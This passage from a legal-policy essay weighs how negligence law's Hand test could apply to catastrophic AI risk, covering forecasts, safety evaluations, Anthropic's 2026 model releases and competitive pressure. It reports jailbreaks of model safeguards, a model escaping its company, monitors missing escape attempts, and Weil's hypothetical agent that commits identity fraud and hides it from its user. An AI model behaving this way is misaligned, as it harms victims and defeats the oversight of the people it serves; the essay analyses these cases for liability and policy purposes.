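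Narayanan does not reject all AI forecasting. He co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the panel of 339 experts behind the 2026 survey and reported forecasts such as AI's share of US electricity use. Researchers can check forecasts like these because they come due within a few years.

The essay is about public policy and acknowledges that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Negligence law involves both public and private decisions. A developer deciding whether to run a safety test is making a private decision, but a court that later orders it to pay damages is using state power.

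A court can avoid part of the problem because it does not need an exact probability. If the loss is $114 quadrillion, a $60 million safety test is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 1.9 billion. If the total risk is 20%, as the worried group thought, the test needs to remove more than about 1 part in 380 million of that risk. If the total is 0.12%, as the sceptics thought, it needs to remove more than about 1 part in 2.3 million. The two groups could therefore agree about the test despite their very different estimates of the risk. This conclusion is not completely secure, because the sceptics' figure is also a guess. If the true risk were a million times lower than 0.12%, the test would have to remove nearly half of it.

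### Evidence about a single model

Most of the direct evidence about a particular model comes from capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also tests safeguards. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

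Taking forty times longer to break a safeguard does not make a catastrophe forty times less likely. If anyone prepared to commit mass murder would happily spend several hours on the task, the delay prevents nothing. A court would need further estimates to get from the test to Hand's formula. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone tries to use the model to cause extinction, a 1 in 2 chance that this person defeats the safeguards, a 1 in 100 chance that the model then provides decisive help, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the attack kills everyone. The probability of extinction by this route is:

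1/10 × 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 2 million

A safeguard that halved the attacker's chance of getting through would reduce the probability by 1 in 4 million. Testers can measure the chance of getting through fairly well and learn something about how much help the model gives. Nobody can test the other two figures, and a tenfold error in each would change the answer a hundredfold.

The most useful experiments compare what people can do with and without the model. In a 2024 RAND study, researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and having a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. This result applies only to the models of the time, which were far weaker than today's.

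Developers also publish their own safety assessments and use them in court. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company answered that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing and cited its published safety scorecard. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned evaluation into a week. Ramakrishnan cites both documents. A scorecard can show that a company tested for a danger, but passing means only that the model met the standard the company used. A court cannot tell from a pass how likely the harm was or how much another month of testing would have reduced the risk.

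*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce such figures, borrowed from terrorism insurance. Under a US federal programme, insurers receive a detailed description of an imaginary attack and estimate what it would cost them. One describes a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and gives the street corner in Atlanta and the wind speed. Under the proposal, one team would write similar scenarios about AI, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process.

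Their reason is that AI risk analysts face something worse than unknown probabilities. They do not have a complete list of what could go wrong, and a disaster that nobody has imagined cannot have a probability in anyone's calculation. Each new scenario adds one to the list. The underlying mathematics starts from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

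X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ

The number of events, n, and the loss from each, Z, are both uncertain. If such an event happens on average once every thousand years and each costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year.

To apply the Hand test, the underwriters could price the same scenario twice, once with the precaution the developer failed to take and once without it. Suppose they put the annual chance of a $100 billion cyberattack at 1% without a monitoring system and 0.8% with it. The system would reduce the expected loss by 0.2% of $100 billion, or $200 million a year, so the developer should have bought it if it cost less than that. Carpenter and colleagues already want scenarios to include details about what might have prevented the harm.

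The Atlanta exercise is a limited precedent because insurers estimate only their losses from the attack, not its probability, which is harder to estimate. Underwriters have a reason to be accurate because their employers lose money if they are wrong. That incentive is absent for extinction scenarios, since no insurer would be left to pay claims. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove the deepest uncertainty. The process would probably help a court most with accidents that cost billions of dollars but leave nearly everyone alive.

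### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A developer might answer a plaintiff with a careful argument that catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

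P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks solid, so its readers think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, they still think disaster has only a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

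Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its calculations contain a mistake. If the theory, model and calculations each have a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 97% chance. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong.

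Ord and colleagues argue that when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any flaw in the report will mean that the true risk is higher. They accept the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower, but only for moderate estimates.

The chance of disaster if the argument fails is a greater difficulty for a court, because it is usually another guess. If it is 1 in a billion rather than 1 in 1,000, the adjustment almost vanishes. A plaintiff who could choose this figure freely could again make an argument close to Pascal's mugging. Evidence about the model can limit the choice. If the developer's own tests show that the model can find serious flaws in software that hospitals and power stations use, a failure of its safeguards is much more worrying than for a model without that skill.

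The formula also shows why an independent review can be a worthwhile precaution. In the example, suppose a reviewer had a 50% chance of finding any serious flaw, and the developer would fix whatever the reviewer found. The review would reduce the probability of disaster by about 1 in 2 million, far more than the 1 in 1.9 billion needed to justify spending $60 million. A second safety argument based on different assumptions helps similarly, because both arguments would have to fail.

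A safety argument for AI can also become less reliable as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, says that safety increasingly depends on the ability to audit models before deployment, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. It also examines how more capable models could weaken this oversight. For example, developers often look for signs of harmful plans in the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. They would learn less from this check if the model could solve the same problem without writing out its reasoning.

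These results make it more likely that an argument of the form "we would have noticed" is flawed. They also mean that two safeguards are not independent if both rely on the same written reasoning. None of the results gives a probability of catastrophe.

### Getting the evidence into court

A judge has to admit this evidence before a jury can hear it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for excluding unreliable scientific testimony. Among other things, they consider whether an expert's theory is testable, peer-reviewed, and generally accepted in the field. Some state courts still rely mainly on general acceptance, the older federal test.

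Johnson applied these factors to the Large Hadron Collider and found that none of them helped. The critics' theory could be confirmed only by a disaster that killed everyone, and years of safe operation could not prove that the machine would stay safe. The critics had not published in the leading physics journals, but they had put their papers online, where physicists examined them at length. General acceptance strongly favoured CERN, but the plaintiffs claimed that physicists had misjudged the risk of their own experiment, so relying on what most physicists thought would let the defendants' profession judge its own case.

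Evidence about a particular AI model would do better on the first factor. Other researchers can repeat a test of how often a monitor misses an escape attempt and measure the error rate. A witness who says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has no comparable test, and a lawyer could use Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to attack the figure. A judge might reasonably admit the tests and exclude the p(doom) estimate. The jury would then have evidence closer to what the marginal Hand test requires.

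Johnson also observed that every expert on the collider had a personal stake, because each feared for either their livelihood or their life. Experts on AI have personal stakes too, but it is harder to tell which way they are biased. An employee who calls the company's technology deadly would normally seem credible, because the statement could damage the employer. Yet Axios notes that some people took Hubinger's warning as marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The careers of academics who study AI risk depend on the risk being serious, and a developer's witnesses may own its shares.

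Johnson proposes that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusions. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the piece of foam that damaged the shuttle. A judge who cannot follow the physics can still ask whether a theory is new, whether the chain of argument is long, and whether managers put pressure on the people checking it. The answers help a judge assess how likely a safety argument is to be flawed. In a case against an AI developer, a court could ask whether the company shortened its testing or overruled its safety staff. The answers would not give the court a probability, but they could show that the developer had no good basis for the low probability it relied on.

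### Who loses when nobody can prove a number

A plaintiff has to prove negligence on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. If neither side can show how much a precaution would have reduced the risk, the plaintiff loses. The plaintiff must prove that a reasonable developer would have taken the precaution. The catastrophe itself does not have to be more likely than not, as the Mississippi court explained in the gasoline drum case.

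Judges could apply that standard in two ways. Suppose the evidence leaves a 60% chance that a safety test would have achieved nothing and a 40% chance that it would have cut the risk of extinction by 1 in a million. A judge who treats the size of the reduction as an ordinary fact will find that it was probably zero, so the developer was not negligent in skipping the test. A judge who averages the possibilities gets a reduction of 1 in 2.5 million. If extinction would be a loss of $114 quadrillion, that reduction is worth about $46 billion, and the developer was negligent if the test would have cost $60 million.

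Averaging fits the Hand test better, because a reasonable person does not refuse a cheap precaution just because it has a 60% chance of being useless. Homeowners buy smoke alarms they expect never to need. But averaging makes speculative claims easier to win, since a small chance of an enormous benefit can justify almost any expense. A court that averaged would need a minimum standard of evidence, such as the German requirement of a coherent account of how the disaster could happen.

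A plaintiff may need less proof once a model has hurt someone. Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide, should itself count as evidence of negligence. In the milder version, the jury could find for the plaintiff without further proof of breach. In the stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care, and would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. Courts already allow a similar inference for the kinds of accidents that usually result from carelessness. The proposal cannot help someone who sues before any malfunction.

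The plaintiff must also prove that the missing test would have prevented the injury, and uncertainty makes this difficult too. Courts often relax the rules here as well. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

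### The incentive not to look

Much of the evidence a plaintiff would need would come from the developer, and liability gives the developer a reason not to create it. As Ramakrishnan explains, a company that investigates a danger may leave documents showing that its product can cause the harm and that managers knew. Those documents can help a plaintiff prove causation and can lead to punitive damages. The company can also use its research to show that it was careful, but this benefit may not outweigh the legal risk. Makers of toxic substances have long faced the same incentive. Regulators often require other manufacturers to test and report, while American AI developers face much weaker requirements.

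The incentive can also affect how a company releases a model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what customers do with it. If it publishes the model's files instead, anyone can run them privately, and the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Publishing the files can therefore lower the developer's chance of being held liable, even though it is the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, because choosing the riskier release without a good reason may itself be a breach.

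In principle, a developer gains nothing under the Hand test by failing to look for a danger, because if a reasonable developer would have tested for it, the test can count as a precaution the developer failed to take. In practice, the developer has an advantage because the plaintiff would have to show what a test that nobody ran would have found. Judges could reduce this advantage by presuming that the test would have revealed the danger that later appeared, much as they often presume that people would have heeded a warning that was never given. But courts would apply this presumption only after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that government bodies or neutral outside experts need the power to check that developers are investigating the risks.

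## What does precaution cost when it means delaying or withholding a model?

The remaining term of the Hand test is B, the burden of the precaution. In a suit over an AI model, B could be almost any size, because the plaintiff might argue that the developer should have tested for another week or should never have trained the model. A week of testing adds salary and computing costs. A long delay also means losing the good the model would have done in the meantime, and much of that good may go to people who never pay the developer.

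### From another test to no model at all

More testing is usually the cheapest precaution. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic offered outside testers a bounty for breaking its safeguards, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. At a guess of $500 an hour, 1,000 hours of testing would cost $500,000. If extinction is a loss of $114 quadrillion, that testing is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 230 billion. Some checks are also quick. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that an early version of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, would not damage the company's own systems before letting its staff use it widely.

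Stronger safeguards need more staff and make the model less useful. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved people from other teams in the month before launch to double the number working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The most important of these are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but it affects biologists more because the weaker model answers most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic says its own protein designers did parts of their work about ten times faster with an unrestricted version. Any delay the safeguard causes to other researchers' drugs is part of its burden under the Hand test.

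Better security protects a model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run a copy. Ramakrishnan points out that a hostile government or dishonest employee who steals the weights can misuse a model even if the developer never meant to release it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests that AI companies may simply be unable to keep out a determined state. If so, a court should credit even an expensive security programme only with the thefts it would prevent.

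The more burdensome precautions restrict who can use the model. A structured release gives some users more access than others, and a staged release gives some users access earlier. Delaying the release for everyone, keeping the model inside the company for good, and not training it are more restrictive still. Keeping a model inside the company leaves some danger, because staff still use it and thieves can steal it. Ramakrishnan mentions the first known case of a misaligned model that escaped from the company using it and caused trouble outside.

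### The Mythos and Fable releases

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is good evidence that developers have choices besides releasing a model or scrapping it, though a developer might tell a court otherwise. In April the company decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead it gave access to organisations that could use the same skill to repair software. *Claude Project Glasswing*, published by Anthropic, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

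Nine weeks later the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly this happened, given that Anthropic had recently thought no existing safeguards could make such a model safe. The company sold the same underlying model in two forms. According to its system card, a published safety assessment, Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is only for trusted partners. Anthropic has kept this division for later versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions a small set of vetted organisations and an extension of Project Glasswing to about 150 more.

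Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws it should have refused to look for and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. On June 12, after learning of this, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the end of the restrictions about two weeks later, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work.

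The nineteen-day shutdown shows that a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. The developer could not have withdrawn the model if it had published the weights, and a plaintiff could reasonably argue that keeping the ability to withdraw a model is itself a low-burden precaution.

These events are weaker evidence of what the law requires, because a company may take more care than a reasonable developer would. Anthropic wrote that its safety policy had not required it to hold Mythos Preview back. It was worried about cyberattacks rather than extinction, and judged that the model's catastrophic risks were low. A plaintiff could use the episode to show that a restricted release is practical and costs perhaps $100 million, but would need other evidence that restricting a release makes extinction less likely.

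### Whose costs count

Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $1 billion in sales. If its customers spent most of that money on a rival's model that was nearly as good, the rival would gain most of what the developer lost. Society would lose only the difference in usefulness between the two models. Similarly, when a developer loses its lead over competitors, someone else gains it. The $100 million of free use in Project Glasswing also overstates the social cost, because the partners received something valuable.

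The developer's private cost of delay can also be far below the cost to society. A hospital might pay a few thousand dollars for a model that helps its doctors save dozens of patients, and a software company that uses the model to repair a flaw protects people who have never heard of the model. The developer earns little from these benefits, but patients and the public lose them if it delays the release.

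The Hand test should count the social cost of delaying or withholding a model. In the Anna C case, Hand counted the bargee's freedom to go ashore, even though the bargee, not the barge's owner, would have lost it. Ramakrishnan quotes a similar principle from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which a federal appeals court used in *Matthews v. Ashland Chemical* (1983). The principle compares a risk with the "social utility" of the defendant's conduct, which is broader than the defendant's profit.

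Some of the lost benefits are safety benefits. Outside researchers who study how a model works internally usually need its weights, so a company that keeps them secret makes this research harder. Withholding a model that finds software flaws also leaves defenders without it. In the marginal Hand test, the added risk belongs in P₁, the probability of harm that remains after the precaution. If withholding a model prevents ten attacks but leaves defenders unable to stop four others, a court should credit the precaution with preventing a net six.

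### Should liability or subsidies take account of benefits to others?

Ramakrishnan thinks these external benefits are a strong reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. Suppose that releasing a model would earn the developer $100 million, give other people $900 million of benefits they do not pay for, and cause $300 million of expected harm. Society would gain a net $700 million. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm without receiving the external benefits. It would expect to lose $200 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it. Under negligence, a court could find the release reasonable, and the developer would go ahead.

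In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which Ramakrishnan cites, an English court reasoned that if a dangerous machine did not earn enough to pay for the damage it caused, the public was better off without it. Ramakrishnan replies that vaccines are probably a counterexample, because liability seems to have driven some makers out of a market that greatly benefited everyone else.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in 2018 that, in principle, strict liability should be combined with subsidies. In the example, a $900 million subsidy would turn the developer's loss into a $700 million gain, equal to society's gain. If the expected harm were $1.2 billion instead, the developer would lose $200 million even with the subsidy, so it would not release the model. No court would have to decide whether the release was reasonable. Weil makes the same proposal for AI and notes that Congress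 already spends billions on grants, tax credits and similar support. He considers freedom from liability a poorly targeted subsidy because it rewards developers for creating risks as well as benefits.

Ramakrishnan's best reply is that a general subsidy would not correct developers' incentives in the many small decisions they make about how a model behaves. For example, a user might ask for code that is probably for a legitimate purpose but could help an attacker. The developer would receive the subsidy whether or not the model helped, but under strict liability it would have to pay only if the model helped and someone misused the code. The developer would therefore train the model to refuse too often. To correct this, the government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which no legislature is likely to attempt.

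This argument is convincing for individual answers but less so for the decision to release an entire model, because a grant or prize could depend on that decision. Weil adds that liability does little damage to innovation if developers can reduce the risk without losing much of the benefit. Fable 5 is a fair example, since more than 95% of its sessions never involve the weaker model. Under negligence, a judge deciding whether a developer should have withheld a model must also estimate the value of future drugs, software repairs and scientific discoveries. Governments face the same difficulty when they set subsidies, and the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate that value.

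### The price of waiting

Delaying advanced AI as a whole could mean losing enormous benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. Jones later summarised the result as showing that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality.

Someone who expects to live another 40 years without advanced AI and 80 years with it could accept a 50% chance of immediate death without losing any expected years of life. Longer life can therefore justify risks that extra income would not, because each additional dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. In earlier work, Jones found that people value their lives more as they grow richer, so they may do best to slow or even stop a risky technology.

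But the choice between AI and no AI is different from the choice between AI now and AI a year later. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, a year's delay would cost 30 million lives. Dividing this by the eight billion people whom extinction would kill gives the break-even reduction:

30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.375%, or about 1 in 270

The money value of a life doesn't affect the comparison because it appears on both sides. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, the delay would result in 600,000 more deaths, and the break-even reduction in risk would fall to about 1 in 13,000. People who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, so counting years of life rather than lives would make the loss from delay look smaller, unless AI also slowed ageing.

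The same method works for growth. Suppose AI would raise the growth of a $100 trillion world economy from 2% to 10% a year. A one-year delay would leave output at $102 trillion instead of $110 trillion after the first year, and lower than it would have been in every later year. The undiscounted shortfall over ten years would be about $130 trillion. The table compares these figures with those for cheaper precautions, again using a loss of $114 quadrillion.

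| Precaution | Assumed burden | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of outside testing | $500,000 | 1 in 230 billion |
| Restricted release, at the cost of Project Glasswing | $104 million | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| One model delayed for a month | $1 billion | 1 in 114 million |
| All advanced AI delayed for a year, counting ten years of lost growth | $130 trillion | 1 in 900 |
| All advanced AI delayed for a year, if AI would halve deaths | 30 million lives | 1 in 270 |

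The sceptical and worried forecasters could agree on a cheap safety test but would disagree about a worldwide delay. If a year's delay led to 30 million deaths, the sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12%, would not find it worthwhile even if it removed the whole risk. The worried group, who put the risk at 20%, would find it worthwhile if it removed only about a fiftieth of that risk.

Economists also disagree about whether waiting makes people safer. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which humanity is passing through a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but too poor to spend enough on safety. Faster growth might lower the total risk by shortening this period. Jones also cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that delay can be best when a new technology's harms are irreversible, as extinction is. The argument for faster growth is stronger if humanity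 faces serious danger every year whatever AI developers do. If the danger comes mainly from introducing AI before anyone knows how to control it, there is a better case for delay, provided that researchers use the extra time to learn.

Jones points out that the United States accepted a loss of nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He doubts that this was the ideal amount, and the disruption was short. Still, the episode is evidence that a large economic loss does not by itself make a precaution unreasonable.

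A single lawsuit would rarely involve a burden on this scale. If one company delayed one model by three months and this slowed the whole field by a day, the burden would be one day of lost benefits. At 30 million lives a year, that is about 82,000 lives, and the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 97,000 to offset it. A developer could not fairly claim the benefits of all future AI as the burden of holding back one model, any more than a plaintiff could claim all of p(doom) as the risk from that model.

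### If a rival will release anyway

Developers often say that holding back would achieve nothing because a competitor would go ahead, and some have written this into their safety policies. Fortune (2025) described criticism of a clause in OpenAI's framework that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, but it changed its policy in February 2026. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the revised policy, Anthropic also warned that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

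The factual part of this argument concerns P₀ − P₁, the amount by which restraint would reduce the risk. That amount depends on whether the rival's model would create the same danger anyway or add a separate one. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either model alone would carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction through misuse. If the same terrorist could use either one, withholding one would leave the risk at 1 in 10,000. With misalignment, however, each model might escape control by itself. If each carried an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of causing extinction this way, releasing both would make the total about 2 in 10,000, and withholding one would cut it by nearly half even if the rival released the other.

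A court could test the argument with evidence. After the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the code to exploit one of them. So blocking that behaviour in Fable 5 probably gave the public little protection. Anthropic could not have made the same argument about Mythos-class hacking skills that no other model had.

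Restraint can also be useful when a rival is certain to catch up. Ramakrishnan cites a remark by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, that other companies would soon match Mythos Preview and that openly available Chinese models would do so within a year and a half. Restricting Mythos Preview could not prevent that, but it could give defenders time to repair software before attackers had the same tools. The benefit is then the risk removed during the delay, plus any lasting benefit from the repairs.

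Releasing a model may also make rivals more dangerous. Weil imagines Meta publishing a model, Chinese companies learning from it, and OpenAI rushing out something harmful to stay ahead. He thinks no court would hold Meta liable for the harm. A developer that holds back a model may therefore provide a safety benefit for which it gets no legal credit.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the Anna C case, Hand rejected the legal part of the argument, that a company cannot be negligent for doing what its whole industry does. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs had heard the forecast and taken shelter, and Hand concluded that these two would have done the same if they had received it. Their owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Hand replied that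 a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new and available device, and that courts must decide what care requires. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

An AI developer therefore could not defend a missing safeguard just by showing that its competitors had also omitted it. It also would not help that several companies had reserved the right to relax their standards if others did. Custom may favour the plaintiff, since GovAI counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and a developer without one would have to explain why.

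However, *The T.J. Hooper* does not refute the factual argument that one developer's precaution would leave the risk unchanged. A radio would have saved the barges whether or not other tugs had one, but a safeguard on one AI model may save nobody if attackers can switch to another. If a developer proves that its precaution would not reduce the risk, the Hand test does not require it.

But every developer could say the same about the others, and all of them could then release a model that none should. Courts could avoid this by judging each developer on the assumption that the others behave efficiently, as economists recommend when either of two parties could prevent an accident. A company could then not excuse its own carelessness by saying it expected its rivals to be careless. Hand did not accept this excuse from the Anna C's owner either. He treated the likely carelessness of others in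 the harbour as a reason for the owner to take more care.

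## Can releasing a model be negligent in itself?

Most negligence cases concern how somebody did something rather than the decision to do it. In the Anna C case, for example, Hand asked whether the barge's owner should have kept a bargee aboard. After an AI disaster, a plaintiff might need to challenge the decision to release the model, since a developer could adopt every known safeguard and still release a model that was too dangerous. Weil and Ramakrishnan, both law professors, disagree about whether negligence law allows such a challenge.

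### Why the plaintiff must name a precaution

To win, a plaintiff must usually name a precaution that the defendant failed to take, not just show that the defendant caused harm and seems to have been careless. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady 2019) lists cases that plaintiffs lost because they could not name one. In one case, something cut a boy in a Home Depot store while his older sister was rocking him on a roll of carpet. His parents could not identify the object or say what the store should have done about it, and a Tennessee appeals court held that the store was entitled to win without a trial.

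A plaintiff must identify a precaution that would have done more good than harm. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), a storm brought a power line down onto a telephone wire, and the noise traumatised a woman who was on the phone. She argued that the power company should have insulated its lines or hung wire baskets beneath them. The New Hampshire Supreme Court rejected both ideas because they would have kept fallen lines live, increasing the risk of electrocution for people in the street. A better precaution might have existed, but she had to identify it.

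The precaution must also have been able to prevent the accident, so a plaintiff may have to argue for a more demanding one. Grady gives the example of a dam whose owner built the wall 110 feet high when the ideal height was 120 feet. A flood then came that only a wall at least 125 feet high could have held back. If the plaintiff argues that the wall should have been 120 feet high, the owner was careless but isn't liable, because the water would have come over that wall too.

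The plaintiff therefore has to name a higher wall, perhaps 126 feet, and show that it was worth building. Suppose the owner built to 110 feet and each additional foot costs $10,000. The first additional foot saves about $15,000 in expected flood damage, and the saving per foot falls steadily to $10,000 at 120 feet and $7,000 at 126. Going from 110 to 126 feet would have cost $160,000 and saved about $176,000, so the plaintiff wins. If the owner had built to 120 feet, the last six feet would have cost $60,000 and saved only $51,000, so the plaintiff would have lost.

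The comparison starts from what the defendant actually did, so a careless defendant leaves the plaintiff more untaken precautions to choose from. In an AI case, withholding the model would almost certainly have prevented the harm, but it is also the most burdensome precaution and the hardest to justify.

### Care and activity

Economists distinguish how carefully someone does an activity from how much of it they do. A driver's level of care includes speed and attention, while the activity level is the number of miles driven. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that a negligence rule encourages the right level of care but too much activity. Careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, but they do not have to pay for the harm, so they ignore this risk when deciding whether to drive. If a trip is worth $3 to the driver and imposes $5 of expected harm on pedestrians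 even with careful driving, the driver will still go.

Careful taxi companies also do not pay for the accidents they still cause, so their fares leave out this cost and people take too many taxis. An AI developer that adopted every safeguard the law required could likewise set its prices without counting the remaining danger to the public.

Courts could in theory correct this by asking whether each trip was worth its risk, but they hardly ever do. Ramakrishnan imagines a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians for little benefit, yet few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for driving them. A common explanation is that courts are not good at working out how much of an activity is best. Causation is also a problem, because even if a court knew that someone drove 10% too much, the victim could not show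 that the accident happened during the excess 10%.

These reasons apply less well to releasing an AI model. A release is one decision, made on a known date, often after the developer has written a safety assessment. If the model then causes harm, nobody has to work out which part of the activity was excessive.

### Failures that no safeguard could prevent

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil nevertheless expects courts to treat AI developers much as they treat drivers. When someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, the court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. By analogy, Weil expects a court to ask whether an AI developer did the standard training and testing, but not whether the developer should have built or released a system that nobody fully understands. If someone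 gets around a model's safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam, Weil thinks the developer will probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives an example in which the harm comes from the model's own choices. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way to do this is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The victims would have to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may be no such precaution.

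Weil argues in a 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that some failures come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". Negligence law cannot help the victims of those failures, because there was no reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If this is right, most of the danger from advanced AI could fall outside negligence, because the worst scenarios involve systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Weil therefore favours strict liability.

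Ramakrishnan thinks this is mistaken because not releasing the model is itself a precaution. A developer that releases a model despite a large remaining risk could equally be described as engaging in too much of an activity or as running its business carelessly, and he finds the second description more natural. He cites Gilles's *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels* (1992) for the point that many risky decisions fit either description. For example, someone who drives through thick fog has both made an unnecessary trip and driven carelessly for the conditions.

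If the line is this easy to move, it cannot by itself determine which claims succeed. Ramakrishnan argues that social norms matter more. People accept that others may drive for pleasure, but they do not similarly accept that a developer may release a dangerous AI system because it could not make the system safer. Jurors also receive broad instructions about reasonable care that do not mention activity levels. A developer that told jurors it had released a dangerous model because nobody knew how to fix it would invite punitive damages.

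Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. This is weaker support than it seems, because there have been few cases and companies have commercial reasons not to call their products uncontrollable. It also fits Weil's prediction that trials will be about whether the developer took reasonable precautions.

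Plaintiffs may also have difficulty showing that a developer could have known of the danger. In the English case *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), which Grady discusses, an exceptional frost blocked the plugs on a new system of fire hydrants, and water flooded a house. Cleaning the ice off the plugs would have cost almost nothing, but the waterworks won because its employees had no practical way of knowing that the ice was dangerous. An AI developer could make the same argument about a failure nobody had imagined. Unlike the waterworks, however, a developer whose own researchers warn that they cannot reliably predict their models' behaviour knows that its system might fail in some unforeseen way.

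### A drug that nobody should have sold

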